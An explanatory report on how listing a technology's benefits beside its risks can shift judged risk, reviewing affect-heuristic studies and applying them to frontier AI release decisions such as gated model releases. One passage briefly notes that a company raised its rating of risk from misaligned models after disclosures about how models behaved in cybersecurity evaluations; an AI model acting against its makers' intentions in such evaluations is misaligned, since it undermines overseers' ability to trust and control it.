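# How listing benefits beside risks changes safety decisions

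## What changes when benefits are listed beside risks

People who decide whether a new technology is safe enough to use often work from two written lists: a benefit inventory of the good they expect from it and a risk inventory of the harm it could do. Drug regulators weigh lists like these before they approve a medicine, officials have drawn them up for research on dangerous viruses, and AI companies now write them when they release a new system. Often the same people read both lists in one sitting. The benefit inventory may then change only how willing they are to take a risk, or it may also make the risk itself look smaller.

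The AI case concerns frontier models, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines as general-purpose systems at least as capable as the most advanced existing ones. A company with such a model has to decide whether to release it, to whom, with what safeguards and how soon. Releasing it to anyone means accepting some risk. In the paper's example, the company might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon by following the system's instructions.

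In June 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, listed both the benefits and the risks of a new model in the document announcing its release. The benefits included a report that the payments firm Stripe had used the model to make a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. The company also reported that its own protein designers had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold. The risks included cheaper and easier cyberattacks, and help for someone trying to design a dangerous virus.

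Anthropic released the model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone. Its classifiers, separate AI systems that detect misuse, sent most requests about biology and chemistry, and those related to cybersecurity, to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic kept this arrangement in November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI also reserves unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models for vetted users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

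A reviewer at such a company might read only the risk inventory on Monday and write down a probability of catastrophe, then read about the software and the drugs on Tuesday. Should she change her estimate?

### Weighing and spillover

Reading about benefits usually should not change her probability, though it may change her decision. If she keeps Monday's probability and concludes that faster drug design is worth the risk, she is weighing, which means deciding whether a risk of a given judged size is worth taking for a given benefit. The benefit inventory is meant to support this. If she lowers the probability even though nothing she read on Tuesday had any bearing on hackers or viruses, that is spillover, a change in the judged size of a risk caused only by information about benefits. Spillover can also run the other way, from risk information to judged benefit. It is an error because, for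 example, a stranger's chance of getting virus designs out of a model does not depend on how well the model scores on a finance test.

Koessler and colleagues make the same separation in their definitions. They define risk as the likelihood and severity of harm, and benefits come in only when someone chooses how much risk is acceptable. They also note a recent trend in risk management towards using "risk" for both good and bad outcomes, which makes the two steps harder to keep apart. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, staff assess each threat, then the overall risk, and then explain separately whether the benefits justify it. Separate headings help a reader find the steps, but they can't guarantee that whoever assessed the risk did so without thinking about the benefits.

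People who estimate a risk correctly can still reasonably disagree about how to weigh it against the benefits. Some safety rules include a risk ceiling, a level of risk that no benefit can justify, while others allow a larger risk if the benefit is large enough.

A company can also lower its risk estimates because it wants to release. Koessler and colleagues warn that a fixed limit on risk gives companies a reason to produce low numbers, and that uncertain, subjective methods let them do so. Spillover is different because it could affect even a reviewer with no stake in the outcome, but both problems would make the estimated probability too low.

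### When a benefit is evidence about the risk

Some listed benefits should change the estimate of risk. Before the June release, Anthropic tested how well its models could predict the effect of a genetic change on the assembly of an adeno-associated virus's outer shell. Doctors use these viruses to carry gene therapies into the body. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at this task without being explicitly trained for it. The result is good news for gene therapy, but it is also evidence that the model could help someone design a dangerous virus, and Anthropic reported it as both. A reviewer who had already estimated the probability of harm should raise that estimate after seeing this result listed as a benefit.

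Other benefits do lower the risk. When defenders use a model to find and repair flaws in important software, attackers have fewer flaws to exploit. But attackers can use the same skill. Axios reported that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed vulnerability in the core of Windows. The net effect on risk therefore depends on who has the model and how fast the repairs go out.

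One way to sort the entries is to imagine a reader who cares only about preventing the harm. If an entry would change that reader's estimate of the risk, it is evidence about the risk and also belongs in the risk inventory. The virus test would change the estimate, and so would the day-long code migration, to the extent that it shows the model can work unsupervised for long stretches. A low price would not obviously change it, unless it also lets more attackers use the model.

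The size of a promised reward can also indicate how likely it is. In *Ecologically Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, Pleskac and Hertwig (2014) examined real gambles, from roulette and life insurance to scientific publication and artificial insemination, and found that large payoffs regularly came with small probabilities. Someone who hears of a huge prize and infers that it is unlikely is therefore reasoning well. When an AI release comes with the promise of a spectacular cure, this finding is a reason to think the cure less likely, but it is no reason to think a separate catastrophe less likely.

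### The decision rule, with numbers

A simple rule shows how much hangs on the probability. Let B be the value of the benefits of a release, L the loss if the release leads to a catastrophe, and p the probability that it does. With B and L in the same unit, release makes sense only if

B > p × L

and only if releasing also does better than the alternatives, such as waiting for better safeguards or restricting access to a few users. The right-hand side is the expected loss.

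Catastrophic risk here means a small probability (p) of very large, often irreversible harm (L) to many people. If the benefit (B) is 100, L is 1,000,000 and p is 0.00001, or one in 100,000, the expected loss is 10 and release has an expected net benefit of 90. If p is instead 0.0001, or one in 10,000, the expected loss is 100, which cancels the benefit. At any higher probability, the expected loss exceeds the benefit.

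A restricted release changes the tipping point. Suppose, for illustration, that limiting the model to vetted users keeps 60 of the 100 units of benefit and cuts the probability of catastrophe to a tenth of what it would be under an unrestricted release.

| p under general release | Expected loss | Net gain, general release | Net gain, restricted release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00001 | 10 | 90 | 59 |
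| 0.00005 | 50 | 50 | 55 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.0002 | 200 | −100 | 40 |

General release is the best choice only in the top row. It stops being the best choice when p reaches about 0.000044, so a reviewer who estimated p at 0.00001 would pick the wrong option if the true value were only four and a half times that. The reviewer can evaluate waiting in the same way, by subtracting the benefits lost during the delay and using whatever lower probability the better safeguards would bring.

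Two of the terms are hard to determine. The first is p, because an attacker turned away by one model may use another. Koessler and colleagues think that where AI worsens an existing danger, limits should usually refer to marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds to what other available systems already pose. They caution that if each company also counts the systems it expects from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

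There is a different difficulty with L, the size of the loss. Under the rule, a one-in-10,000 chance of losing a million is exactly as bad as losing 100 for certain, but some regulators refuse to treat them alike. The Dutch nuclear limit, which the same paper describes, allows an accident that kills 10 people a probability of one in 100,000 a year. For an accident that kills 100, the limit is one in 10 million, although equal expected loss would permit one in a million. The Dutch authorities deliberately give large accidents more weight, without changing the estimate of p.

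Nuclear and aviation regulators at least write such limits as numbers, while AI companies often grade risks in words. The headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) include "very unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "low". A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that act against their makers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". The company cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, which is evidence about the risk and a proper reason to revise the rating. But a reader can't tell from these words whether the estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold, and in the example above a tenfold rise cancels the entire gain.

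An outsider who sees only the decision to release learns even less, and cannot tell whether a committee underestimated the danger or judged it correctly and accepted it. Suppose one committee puts p at 0.00001 and B at 100, and another puts p at 0.0001 and B at 300. Both release, and both can defend the decision by the rule. If the true probability is 0.0001, the first committee underestimated the danger, while the second accepted a risk it judged correctly.

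### Why the estimate might slip

People have little feel for the difference between a probability of 0.00001 and one of 0.0001. Psychologists call this a problem of evaluability, which is how easily a person can judge a number good or bad with nothing to compare it to. Sunstein (2018) writes in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* that people disregard or downplay features they cannot assess in isolation. A probability of disaster, given on its own, seems likely to be one of those features, while a drug that works is much easier to appreciate.

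If the number means little to a reader, they may rely on a feeling instead. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people judge both the risk and the benefit of a thing from one overall good or bad feeling about it, a shortcut they called the affect heuristic. Slovic, Peters and colleagues (2005), in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, describe it as reliance on "risk as feelings", the fast and instinctive reaction to danger, as opposed to "risk as analysis". On this account, we would expect spillover, because good news about a technology makes people feel better about it, and the better feeling lowers their judgment of its risk.

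The idea grew out of surveys that found an inverse correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit. People tend to rate riskier things, such as smoking and food additives, as less beneficial, while they rate vaccines and X-rays high on benefit and low on risk. Actual risks and benefits are often unrelated or rise together. Finucane and colleagues suggest this is because a highly dangerous activity with little benefit is unlikely to survive, since society would ban it, whereas a very useful one may be dangerous or safe. If they are right, learning that a permitted technology is very useful is, if anything, a slight reason to suspect more risk.

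The correlation does not prove spillover, as the same paper explains. A person asked "how risky is this?" may instead judge how risky it is on balance, subtracting the benefits before choosing a number. That person's low rating would reflect both risks and benefits, even though the scale is meant for risk alone. Researchers therefore needed experiments that change what people know about either the risks or the benefits and measure whether their rating of the other changes. Even those experiments leave some doubt about what a rating on a ten-point scale means.

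### Three different things called "together"

Experiments on this subject put benefits and risks, or risky options, "together" in three ways that are easy to confuse.

One way to list benefits beside risks is to give a person both kinds of information. Our reviewer had read only about viruses on Monday, and by Tuesday she had also read about drugs. This arrangement bears most directly on spillover because it changes the benefit information.

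A company might ask one committee to rate both the risks and the benefits of a model (a same-rater design), or ask its security staff to judge the danger and its scientists to judge the usefulness (a split-rater design). Splitting the raters stops anyone from adjusting one rating to fit the other, but the security staff may still know what the model is good for.

Comparing several options side by side is different from listing one option's benefits beside its risks. Hsee, Blount and colleagues called this comparison joint evaluation, in contrast with separate evaluation, in which a person sees each option alone. They collected many cases in which preferences reversed between the two, and explained the reversals by evaluability, the idea that a feature that means little by itself can become decisive when there is a second option to compare it with. Reading "general release" beside "restricted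 release" is joint evaluation, even if no one mentions a benefit. Sunstein leaves open whether either mode is reliable, so side-by-side comparison is not necessarily better.

*The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* (Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues, 2020) uses the terms "joint" and "separate" evaluation for what this report calls a comparison of same-rater and split-rater designs. Some people rated both the risks and the benefits of everyday activities, and others rated only one of the two. No participants chose between options, and those who rated only the risk of skydiving or surgery still knew why someone would choose it.

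## Experiments that told people about a technology's benefits or risks

In 1969 Chauncey Starr used economic data to study how much risk society accepts in return for a given benefit. He assumed that people find the trade-offs they have lived with for years acceptable. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly, surveying members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. Finucane and colleagues cite that survey as an early case of the inverse correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit, but the survey found only a very weak one.

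Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 survey with 75 Americans online, keeping as close to the original wording as they could. They asked one group to rate the benefits to society of 30 activities and technologies, and a different group to rate the gross risk of dying from them, without subtracting any benefits. As in 1978, the two sets of ratings were not significantly related. Handguns scored high on risk and low on benefit (77 and 26), but nuclear power scored high on both (64 and 58) and food colouring low on both (17 and 17).

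The 1978 survey then asked how much safer or riskier each thing would have to be for its risk to be acceptable, and here benefits did count. People tolerated somewhat more risk from things with greater benefits, with correlations of 0.42 among those who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits. They seem to have weighed benefits against risks, with little sign of spillover between the two judgments. Fox-Glassman and Weber did not find even this pattern in their own data.

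It is unclear why later surveys found a strong inverse correlation when this one did not. Having different people rate risks and benefits can't be the whole reason, because Skagerlund and colleagues found almost the same correlation whether or not one person gave both ratings. The instruction to ignore benefits may have mattered, and so may the choice of items. *Characterising the Perceived Risks and Benefits of Some Health Issues*, a survey of 159 people on 15 health matters, found that the direction of the relationship depended on the issue.

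Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, measured the correlation in two ways and judged it robust. They also linked it to liking, since people who liked an activity tended to rate its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it did the opposite. But a survey like this can't show whether the liking or the ratings came first. Someone may think nuclear power is safe because they like it, or like it because they have concluded that it is safe.

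### Ratings against the clock

Finucane and colleagues first tried to rule out the possibility that people were deliberately subtracting benefits from risks. Subtracting takes time, so hurrying people should weaken the correlation between perceived risks and benefits if they are calculating, and strengthen it if they are going by feeling.

Fifty-four psychology students at the University of Western Australia rated 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants, for risk and for benefit. About half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, with a clock running down on the screen, and the others had no time limit.

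The negative correlation between students' ratings of benefit and risk was stronger under time pressure. Calculated across students for each item, it averaged −0.37 with time pressure and −0.12 without. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 with time pressure and 0.07 without. When the correlation was calculated across items for each student, the difference was smaller (−0.45 with time pressure and −0.33 without) and only borderline significant.

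The result fits the affect heuristic, but the two groups did not differ much in how long they thought. Students with the clock spent about 101 seconds on the risk ratings and the others about 127, or roughly 4.4 and 5.5 seconds an item. Neither group deliberated as a reviewer with a long document might. The students also read nothing about the items, so the study can't show whether being told about a benefit changes a risk rating.

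### Reading about one side only

The second experiment tested that directly. Finucane and colleagues asked 219 students at the University of Oregon (the paper also gives the number as 213) to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read a short text about each technology and gave both ratings again. Students were randomly assigned to read three texts that all described high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit. The instructions mentioned that there was another side but left it out for the time being.

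For nuclear power, the high-benefit text described an almost unlimited supply of electricity that did not depend on imported oil. The low-benefit text said that solar power, wind and energy saving could replace nuclear power. Students in the high-risk group read about Chernobyl and about waste that stays dangerous for thousands of years. Those in the low-risk group read that federal regulators worked at every plant and that the accident at Three Mile Island had not harmed anyone's health.

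If people judge a technology's risks and benefits separately, reading about one should not change their rating of the other. The affect heuristic instead predicts that good news about either will raise the benefit rating and lower the risk rating, and that bad news about either will do the reverse.

Both ratings tended to change. Among students who read the low-risk text about nuclear power, the average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Their average benefit rating rose nearly as much, from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not mention benefits. In ten of the 12 combinations of text and technology, the rating that the text did not address moved as predicted. The two exceptions were the low-benefit texts about nuclear power and food preservatives.

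The effect looks weaker in individual answers. Finucane and colleagues counted 657 trials, one for each pairing of student and technology. The rating that the text did not address moved in the predicted direction in 34% of trials, moved the other way in 22% and stayed the same in 44%. In the half of trials where the text changed the rating it addressed as intended, the figures were 45%, 23% and 31%. So there was a tendency, but it did not appear in most trials.

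### The replication

Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022, online 2021) repeated the second experiment in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, using the same three technologies and the same texts. They preregistered the study, setting down their plans before collecting data. Their final sample was 1,552 people, half from the United States and half from the United Kingdom. Their ten-point scales ran from 1 ("not at all risky" or "not at all beneficial") through 5 (moderate) to 10 ("very").

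The table gives the average change in the rating that each text did not address.

| Text | Rating the text did not address | Predicted change | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High benefit | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Up | −0.14 |
| High risk | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |

The first row matters most for benefit inventories. People who read only about a technology's advantages rated it about 0.6 points less risky, with a standard error of about 0.05, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The low-benefit text made people rate the benefits considerably lower, but it did not make them rate the risks higher. It had also failed for two of the three technologies in the original study.

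Risk information lowered judged benefit by 1.01 points, while benefit information lowered judged risk by 0.62. People sometimes change a rating just because they are giving it a second time, and neither experiment included a group that rated everything twice without reading anything in between. Comparing people who read the high text with people who read the low one removes any such drift that the two groups share, and it makes the difference between the two effects larger. Judged benefit differed by 1.75 points between readers of the two risk texts, while judged risk differed by only 0.48 points between readers of the two benefit texts.

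Some of this difference arises because the risk texts were stronger. The replication's statistical model implies that the risk texts produced a gap of about 2.8 points in risk ratings, while the benefit texts produced a gap of about 2.3 points in benefit ratings. That difference is too small to explain why the risk texts produced a gap more than three times as large on the other rating.

Efendić and colleagues attribute most of the asymmetry to the low-benefit text. They suggest that risks may stir feelings more easily than benefits do. Alternatively, readers may know that a technology with little benefit is unlikely to be very dangerous, and this sensible inference may have cancelled out the effect of reading that the benefit was low.

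If the asymmetry holds outside the laboratory, a frightening risk inventory would distort a committee's view of the benefits more than an attractive benefit inventory would distort its view of the risks. Reading both could then make the committee too cautious, but neither experiment measured this combined effect. Efendić and colleagues did show another 192 British participants information about both risks and benefits, the arrangement closest to reading both inventories. They excluded this group from the analysis because they could not test whether information about risks had changed the benefit ratings, or the reverse, when participants saw both.

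### Why the correlations look so large

The replication also reports correlations between judged risk and judged benefit of −0.87 for the American sample and −0.84 for the British one, and the original study reports −0.75. Across the 12 averages used to calculate these correlations, judged risk strongly tended to be lower when judged benefit was higher. The correlations don't show how closely the two were related for individual participants.

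For each of the 12 combinations of text and technology, the researchers calculated one t-value for the rating the text addressed and another for the rating it did not. A t-value is the average change in a rating divided by its standard error, which measures how precisely the study estimated that average. The researchers then correlated the two t-values across the 12 combinations. Averaging over a group hides most of the variation between its members, including everyone whose rating moved in the opposite direction to the one expected.

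A correlation also doesn't measure how large the second change is. Suppose every "high" text raised the rating it targeted by 2 points and lowered the other by 0.02, and every "low" text did the reverse. If the standard errors were the same for every text, the correlation would be a perfect −1, even though a shift of 0.02 is too small to matter. The average changes in points are a much better guide to the size of the effect.

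Averaging ratings across people can make the correlation between perceived risk and benefit much stronger, as it did in Finucane and colleagues' time-pressure study. Among students with no time limit, the correlation was −0.75 when calculated from the average ratings of the 23 items, but −0.12, as given above, when calculated across students item by item.

### Feeling, inference or memory

Both experiments show that information about a technology's benefits can change how people rate its risks, and vice versa, but neither shows that feeling causes the change. Finucane and colleagues did not measure how students felt after reading, and they acknowledge that their two studies do not rule out more deliberate strategies. Efendić and colleagues also say that their replication does not settle the mechanism.

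People may have been rating net risk, meaning the risk after taking benefits into account. They were asked "how risky" they considered the use of a technology to be, and the published wording does not include the 1978 survey's instruction to leave benefits out. That could explain why risk ratings fell after people read the high-benefit texts. But if people were rating net risk, their ratings should also have risen after they read that the benefits were small, and on average they didn't.

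Wording could have a similar effect. Efendić and colleagues point out that people may take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good. If so, part of the inverse correlation reflects how people use the two scales, regardless of how likely they think harm is.

Some readers may have reasonably inferred risk from benefit, or benefit from risk. The high-benefit text said that nuclear power already supplied a substantial share of American electricity, which a reader could take as evidence that the plants mostly run without disaster. Waste that needs guarding for thousands of years is expensive, so a reader of the high-risk text had some reason to think nuclear power less beneficial overall. Efendić and colleagues found that the change in the rating a text addressed, whether risk or benefit, statistically accounted for part of the change in the other rating. We would expect this if people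 infer one from the other, but also if a shared feeling changes both.

Memory is another candidate. In *How Do People Judge Risks*, Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012) asked 33 students in Basel which of two cancers kills more people in Switzerland. They compared two predictors of the answers: the number of deaths from each cancer that a student could recall among family, friends and acquaintances, and the dread each cancer aroused. When both gave a prediction, recalled deaths matched 74% of the choices and dread matched 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. When the students said how much public money the government should spend to prevent one death, dread and recall did equally well, at around 60%.

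Efendić (2021), in *How do People Judge Risk?*, tried to change both what people recalled and how they felt. He asked 143 Americans to think of either two or eight people they knew of who had died from a given cause, and showed them a disturbing picture on some trials. Asking for eight deaths rather than two led to higher estimates of how many people die from that cause, with or without a picture. His data also suggested that recalling deaths might work partly by changing how people feel, in which case memory and affect are not competing explanations.

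This is weak evidence against the affect heuristic, though. The pictures lowered people's reported feelings by only about one point on a 100-point scale, so the experiment hardly tested what a strong feeling would do. In 63% of trials, people could not recall any deaths. Causes of death such as stomach cancer also have no benefits, so neither Efendić nor Pachur and colleagues tested whether reading about benefits changes what people remember. It might, for example by making readers think of power stations that run without trouble. And people cannot recall victims of a disaster that has never happened.

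Other evidence suggests that feelings do affect risk judgments. Efendić and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which photographs of flooded houses raised people's judgments of risk. In their own data, the link between risk and benefit ratings was stronger among people in a more pleasant mood, who may have been relying more on quick impressions. But flood photographs provide examples as well as evoking feelings, and Efendić and colleagues measured mood without trying to change it. *On the relationship between personal experience, affect and risk perception* also points out that researchers often assume feelings drive risk judgments and not the reverse.

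The remedy depends on what caused the effect. If people were rating risk net of benefits, a clearer question would remove much of the effect. It would help less if a good feeling about a technology had made accidents seem less likely. There may be nothing to correct if people were making a sound inference.

### From a rating to a probability

The drop of 0.62 points is about 7% of the scale's range. It does not mean that people thought a disaster was 7% or 0.62 percentage points less likely, because the scale does not use units of probability. The drop is an average, so it could come from small changes in many people's ratings or large changes in a few.

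People's risk ratings depend on more than how often they think something happens. Pachur and colleagues describe an earlier finding that people estimated the fewest deaths from nuclear power but rated its risk highest, apparently because they also considered its potential for disaster. In Pachur and colleagues' own studies, dread had relatively more influence on judgments of "risk" than on judgments of frequency. A risk rating could therefore fall because an accident seems less severe or less worrying, even if its estimated probability hasn't changed.

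Even if the rating did track probability, the size of the change would depend on how a person used the scale. If someone treats a rating of 1 as zero probability and each additional point as an equal increase, moving from 6 to 5.38 lowers their estimate by about 12%. If someone treats each point as a tenfold increase, the same move divides their estimate by about four.

In the earlier release example, general release was the wrong choice if the true probability of catastrophe was about 4.4 times the reviewer's estimate. The second reader's estimate would be off by nearly that factor, while the first reader's error would change the decision only in a borderline case. Participants in these two experiments did not give probabilities, so we can't tell which reader they resembled or whether their estimates of the chance of an accident changed.

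## A study that had different people rate risks and benefits

Skagerlund and colleagues tried to reduce spillover by having different people rate the risks and the benefits of everyday activities, but it made almost no difference.

The researchers recruited 602 Swedes aged 19 to 35 for an online survey with no time limit and assigned them at random to three groups. One group rated how risky 64 activities were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Another rated how beneficial the same activities were. The third group did both, half of them starting with risk. The activities included skydiving, surgery, taking ecstasy, buying stocks, speaking before an audience and playing chess. The researchers dropped 27 people whose answers were plainly invalid, such as those who gave every activity a 1, leaving 575.

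For each activity they averaged the ratings in each group, then correlated average risk with average benefit across the 64 activities. The correlation was −0.85 when the same people rated both and −0.86 when different people did. It was negative for every type of activity, though much weaker for recreation (−0.35) than for health (−0.92), social and economic life (−0.82) or thrill-seeking (−0.76).

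### What the split left in place

Skagerlund and colleagues conclude that people in all three groups probably consulted their feelings about each activity. Someone who has just called skydiving dangerous may feel some pressure to call it useless too, so that the two answers agree, but this can't explain the result in the split groups, where nobody gave a second rating. On this reading, people still bring their attitude to an activity when they are asked only half the questions, so a security analyst who is thrilled about a new model would still be thrilled while she filled in the risk inventory.

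Knowledge alone could also explain the negative correlation. Smoking is dangerous and does little good, while drinking water is safe and necessary. Two groups who knew these facts and felt nothing would still produce a negative correlation. Averages over nearly 200 people reflect what young Swedes generally believe, whether from feeling or knowledge. Skagerlund and colleagues warn against strong conclusions about individuals. The correlations they calculated separately for each person who had rated both risks and benefits averaged only −0.50 and varied a lot (standard deviation 0.33).

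The plainly bad activities don't account for all of the correlation. The average ratings that Skagerlund and colleagues list for each activity in their second study give a correlation of about −0.84 (their text puts it at −0.77). Leaving out ecstasy, cocaine, smoking, snuff, shoplifting, cheating on a partner, speeding, tanning salons and two kinds of casino gambling weakens it only to about −0.75. But the shortened list still ranges from bungee jumping and strong spirits to reading and walking, so real differences between the activities could explain this correlation too.

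The Swedish study gave participants no new information about the activities, so it did not test whether a benefit inventory causes spillover. The people who rated only risk already knew the benefits. By contrast, an analyst who receives only a compound's code name and toxicity figures doesn't know what it is for, so knowledge of its benefits can't lower her risk estimate. To get that protection, an organisation has to keep information about benefits from the people rating risk, as well as having different people rate each. Assessing risks and benefits separately, as the American review of dangerous pathogen research did, is not enough if the risk assessors already know what the research is for.

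Separating the two ratings is only partly possible for an AI model. A risk assessor could work from test results without seeing the launch announcement. But some test results, such as Anthropic's on the shells of gene-therapy viruses, also show a benefit. The company could avoid mentioning that gene therapists want this skill, but it couldn't hide the skill from the person assessing it.

### Reflective people and numerate people

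In their second study, Skagerlund and colleagues looked for the reason some people linked risk and benefit much more closely than others. Forty-one students at Linköping University rated the risks and benefits of the activities and took several mental tests. One was the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people want to say ten. Another test measured numeracy with problems about probability.

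The students' individual correlations averaged −0.54 and ranged from −0.04 to −0.86. They tended to be closer to zero among students who did better on tests of reflection (r = 0.44), numeracy (0.44 in the paper's text, 0.41 in its table), abstract reasoning (0.47) and arithmetic (0.36). This was not true of working memory. Once the researchers took abstract reasoning into account, the relationships with numeracy and arithmetic disappeared, but the one with reflection remained (0.32).

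This result gives some reason to doubt that hiring statisticians would reduce spillover, but the evidence is thin. With 41 students, a correlation of 0.32 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from almost zero to about 0.57. The researchers also tested eight abilities and describe the work as mainly exploratory.

A correlation near zero isn't obviously better, either. A student who thinks cocaine is dangerous and useless, and reading is safe and worthwhile, is right on all four counts, and their ratings will have a strong negative correlation. To find out whether reflective people make less biased judgments, researchers would have to compare people's ratings with actual risks, or tell people about a benefit and see whether their risk ratings changed.

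Skagerlund and colleagues also cite a finding that professional financial traders do better on the reflection test than other bank employees and people outside finance. The traders also took more risks. If reflection weakens the link, we would expect traders to separate risk from benefit better than most people, but a score on three puzzles is very indirect evidence that they do.

### AI researchers and the German public

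*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence about AI specialists. It compared 119 academic AI researchers, mostly in Germany, with 1,100 members of the German public. The journal *AI & Society* published the study as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026).

Each person read 15 statements, drawn at random from a list of 71, about what AI might do within ten years. They rated how likely each development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. Brauner and colleagues converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. On average, the researchers who took part rated the risks lower than the public did (19 against 35) and the benefits higher (15 against −5).

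Across the 71 statements, the correlation between average risk and average benefit ratings was −0.53 for the researchers and −0.52 for the public. The researchers therefore showed the usual pattern about as strongly as the public did.

The groups did differ when Brauner and colleagues compared people instead of statements. Members of the public who gave higher risk ratings overall tended strongly to give lower benefit ratings (a correlation of −0.64). This tendency was much weaker among the researchers (−0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.45 to −0.12). Both correlations partly reflect which statements each person happened to get, since someone who drew several about disasters would give high risk ratings and low benefit ratings whatever they thought of AI.

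Some of the average ratings show where the correlation across statements comes from.

| In ten years, AI … | Researchers: risk | Researchers: benefit | Public: risk | Public: benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| destroys humanity | 31 | −76 | 42 | −29 |
| is misused by criminals | 78 | −62 | 68 | −27 |
| can optimise itself | 30 | 58 | 43 | 12 |
| decides on medical treatments | 13 | 55 | 46 | 6 |
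| improves our health | −19 | 61 | 5 | 31 |
| creates valuable works of art | −24 | 4 | −11 | −38 |

The first two statements describe harms, so people can rate them as having little use without relying on a gut feeling. "Improves our health" describes a benefit. A list with many statements like these will produce an inverse correlation between risk and benefit even among people who judge each one carefully. The researchers rated self-optimising AI as both fairly risky and very useful, so they could judge something to be both when the statement didn't already describe a harm or a benefit.

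Brauner and colleagues raise a related problem, Berkson's paradox. People choosing which developments to ask about tend to include those with a notable risk or benefit and leave out those with neither. Risk and benefit can then be negatively correlated on the list even if they are unrelated in the world.

The researchers rated the risk of the destruction of humanity at 31, which is oddly less than half their rating for an AI that supervises our private lives (65). They thought extinction very unlikely and may have taken "risk" to include probability, although across all 71 statements their risk ratings had almost no correlation with how likely they thought each development was (0.04). Only about 25 researchers rated each statement, so the rating of 31 may also be partly noise. Whatever the explanation, we can't read these ratings as estimates of the chance of a catastrophe.

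The ratings may not even be careful judgments of risk. The typical participant finished the questionnaire in under ten minutes, and Brauner and colleagues say they captured quick, feeling-based evaluations more than considered ones. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which covers the same German public in more detail, reports a correlation of 0.93 between ratings of personal risk and ratings of harm to society. Many harms from AI would affect both, but a correlation that high also suggests that people answered different questions from one general impression.

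*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) reports a survey that used the same 71 statements with 60 people from China and 52 from Germany, most of them young and well educated, recruited through the research team's own social networks. The correlation across people was −0.50 in the Chinese group and −0.34 in the German group, the latter just short of statistical significance. The German group's result was closer to that of the AI researchers than to that of the wider German public, although its members weren't chosen for their knowledge of AI. Youth or education, rather than expertise, might therefore explain part of the weaker link among individual AI researchers, though a sample of 52 is too small to settle this.

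Brauner and colleagues also examined how people weighed risks against benefits, by calculating how closely each person's overall verdict on AI followed their risk and benefit ratings. Benefit counted about three times as much as risk among the researchers (regression weights of 0.62 and −0.20) and about twice as much among the public (0.70 and −0.36). A researcher who saw more danger in AI than colleagues did was therefore only a little more negative about it. The gap between the two groups could be a legitimate difference in how much risk people will accept. It was also much smaller when Brauner and colleagues compared statements instead of people. Benefit then counted about 1.6 times as much as risk for the researchers and 1.4 times for the public.

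### Asking about one risk at a time

A Dutch survey found little sign of an inverse link. In *LLMs for health*, Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026) asked 1,388 adults in September 2025 about using AI chatbots for health questions. The participants came from a panel drawn at random from the population register, so they represent the public better than most online samples do.

The survey came close to having people write both inventories in one sitting. Participants first listed the benefits and risks they could think of. They then read two scenarios, such as asking a chatbot how to manage anaemia, and rated how much they agreed with statements about particular benefits and risks, such as that a chatbot can answer an unlimited number of questions or that it could leak private information. On a five-point scale, agreement averaged 3.65 for benefits and 3.54 for risks, so people generally saw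 both.

The regressions suggest that the two ratings were nearly unrelated. When Beets and colleagues used perceived risk alone to predict whether people intended to use a chatbot, its coefficient was −0.14. Adding perceived benefit to the model changed it to −0.16, while the coefficient for benefit stayed at 0.51. If people who saw more risk had also seen much less benefit, the risk coefficient would have moved towards zero, because risk alone would have picked up some of the influence of benefit.

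The format may be the reason, since it is harder to answer from a general feeling about AI when the question is whether a chatbot could leak your medical data. But some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which raises their risk and benefit scores together and could have hidden an inverse link between the two.

### Estimates first, verdict last

If narrow questions do help, a company can build its decision around them. In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony proposed a procedure of this kind, the mediating assessments protocol, for choices such as whether to buy another firm. The decision makers first agree on the separate assessments that the choice depends on. Then they have people make each assessment from facts, independently of the others. No one forms an overall judgment until all the assessments are finished. Kahneman said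 in an interview carried by the NZ Herald that an essential purpose was "to delay intuition".

For an AI release, one assessment might cover how much the model helps a novice design a virus, another how quickly the company would notice misuse, and a third how much the model could help defenders repair software. The committee would have all three in writing before anyone argued for or against release.

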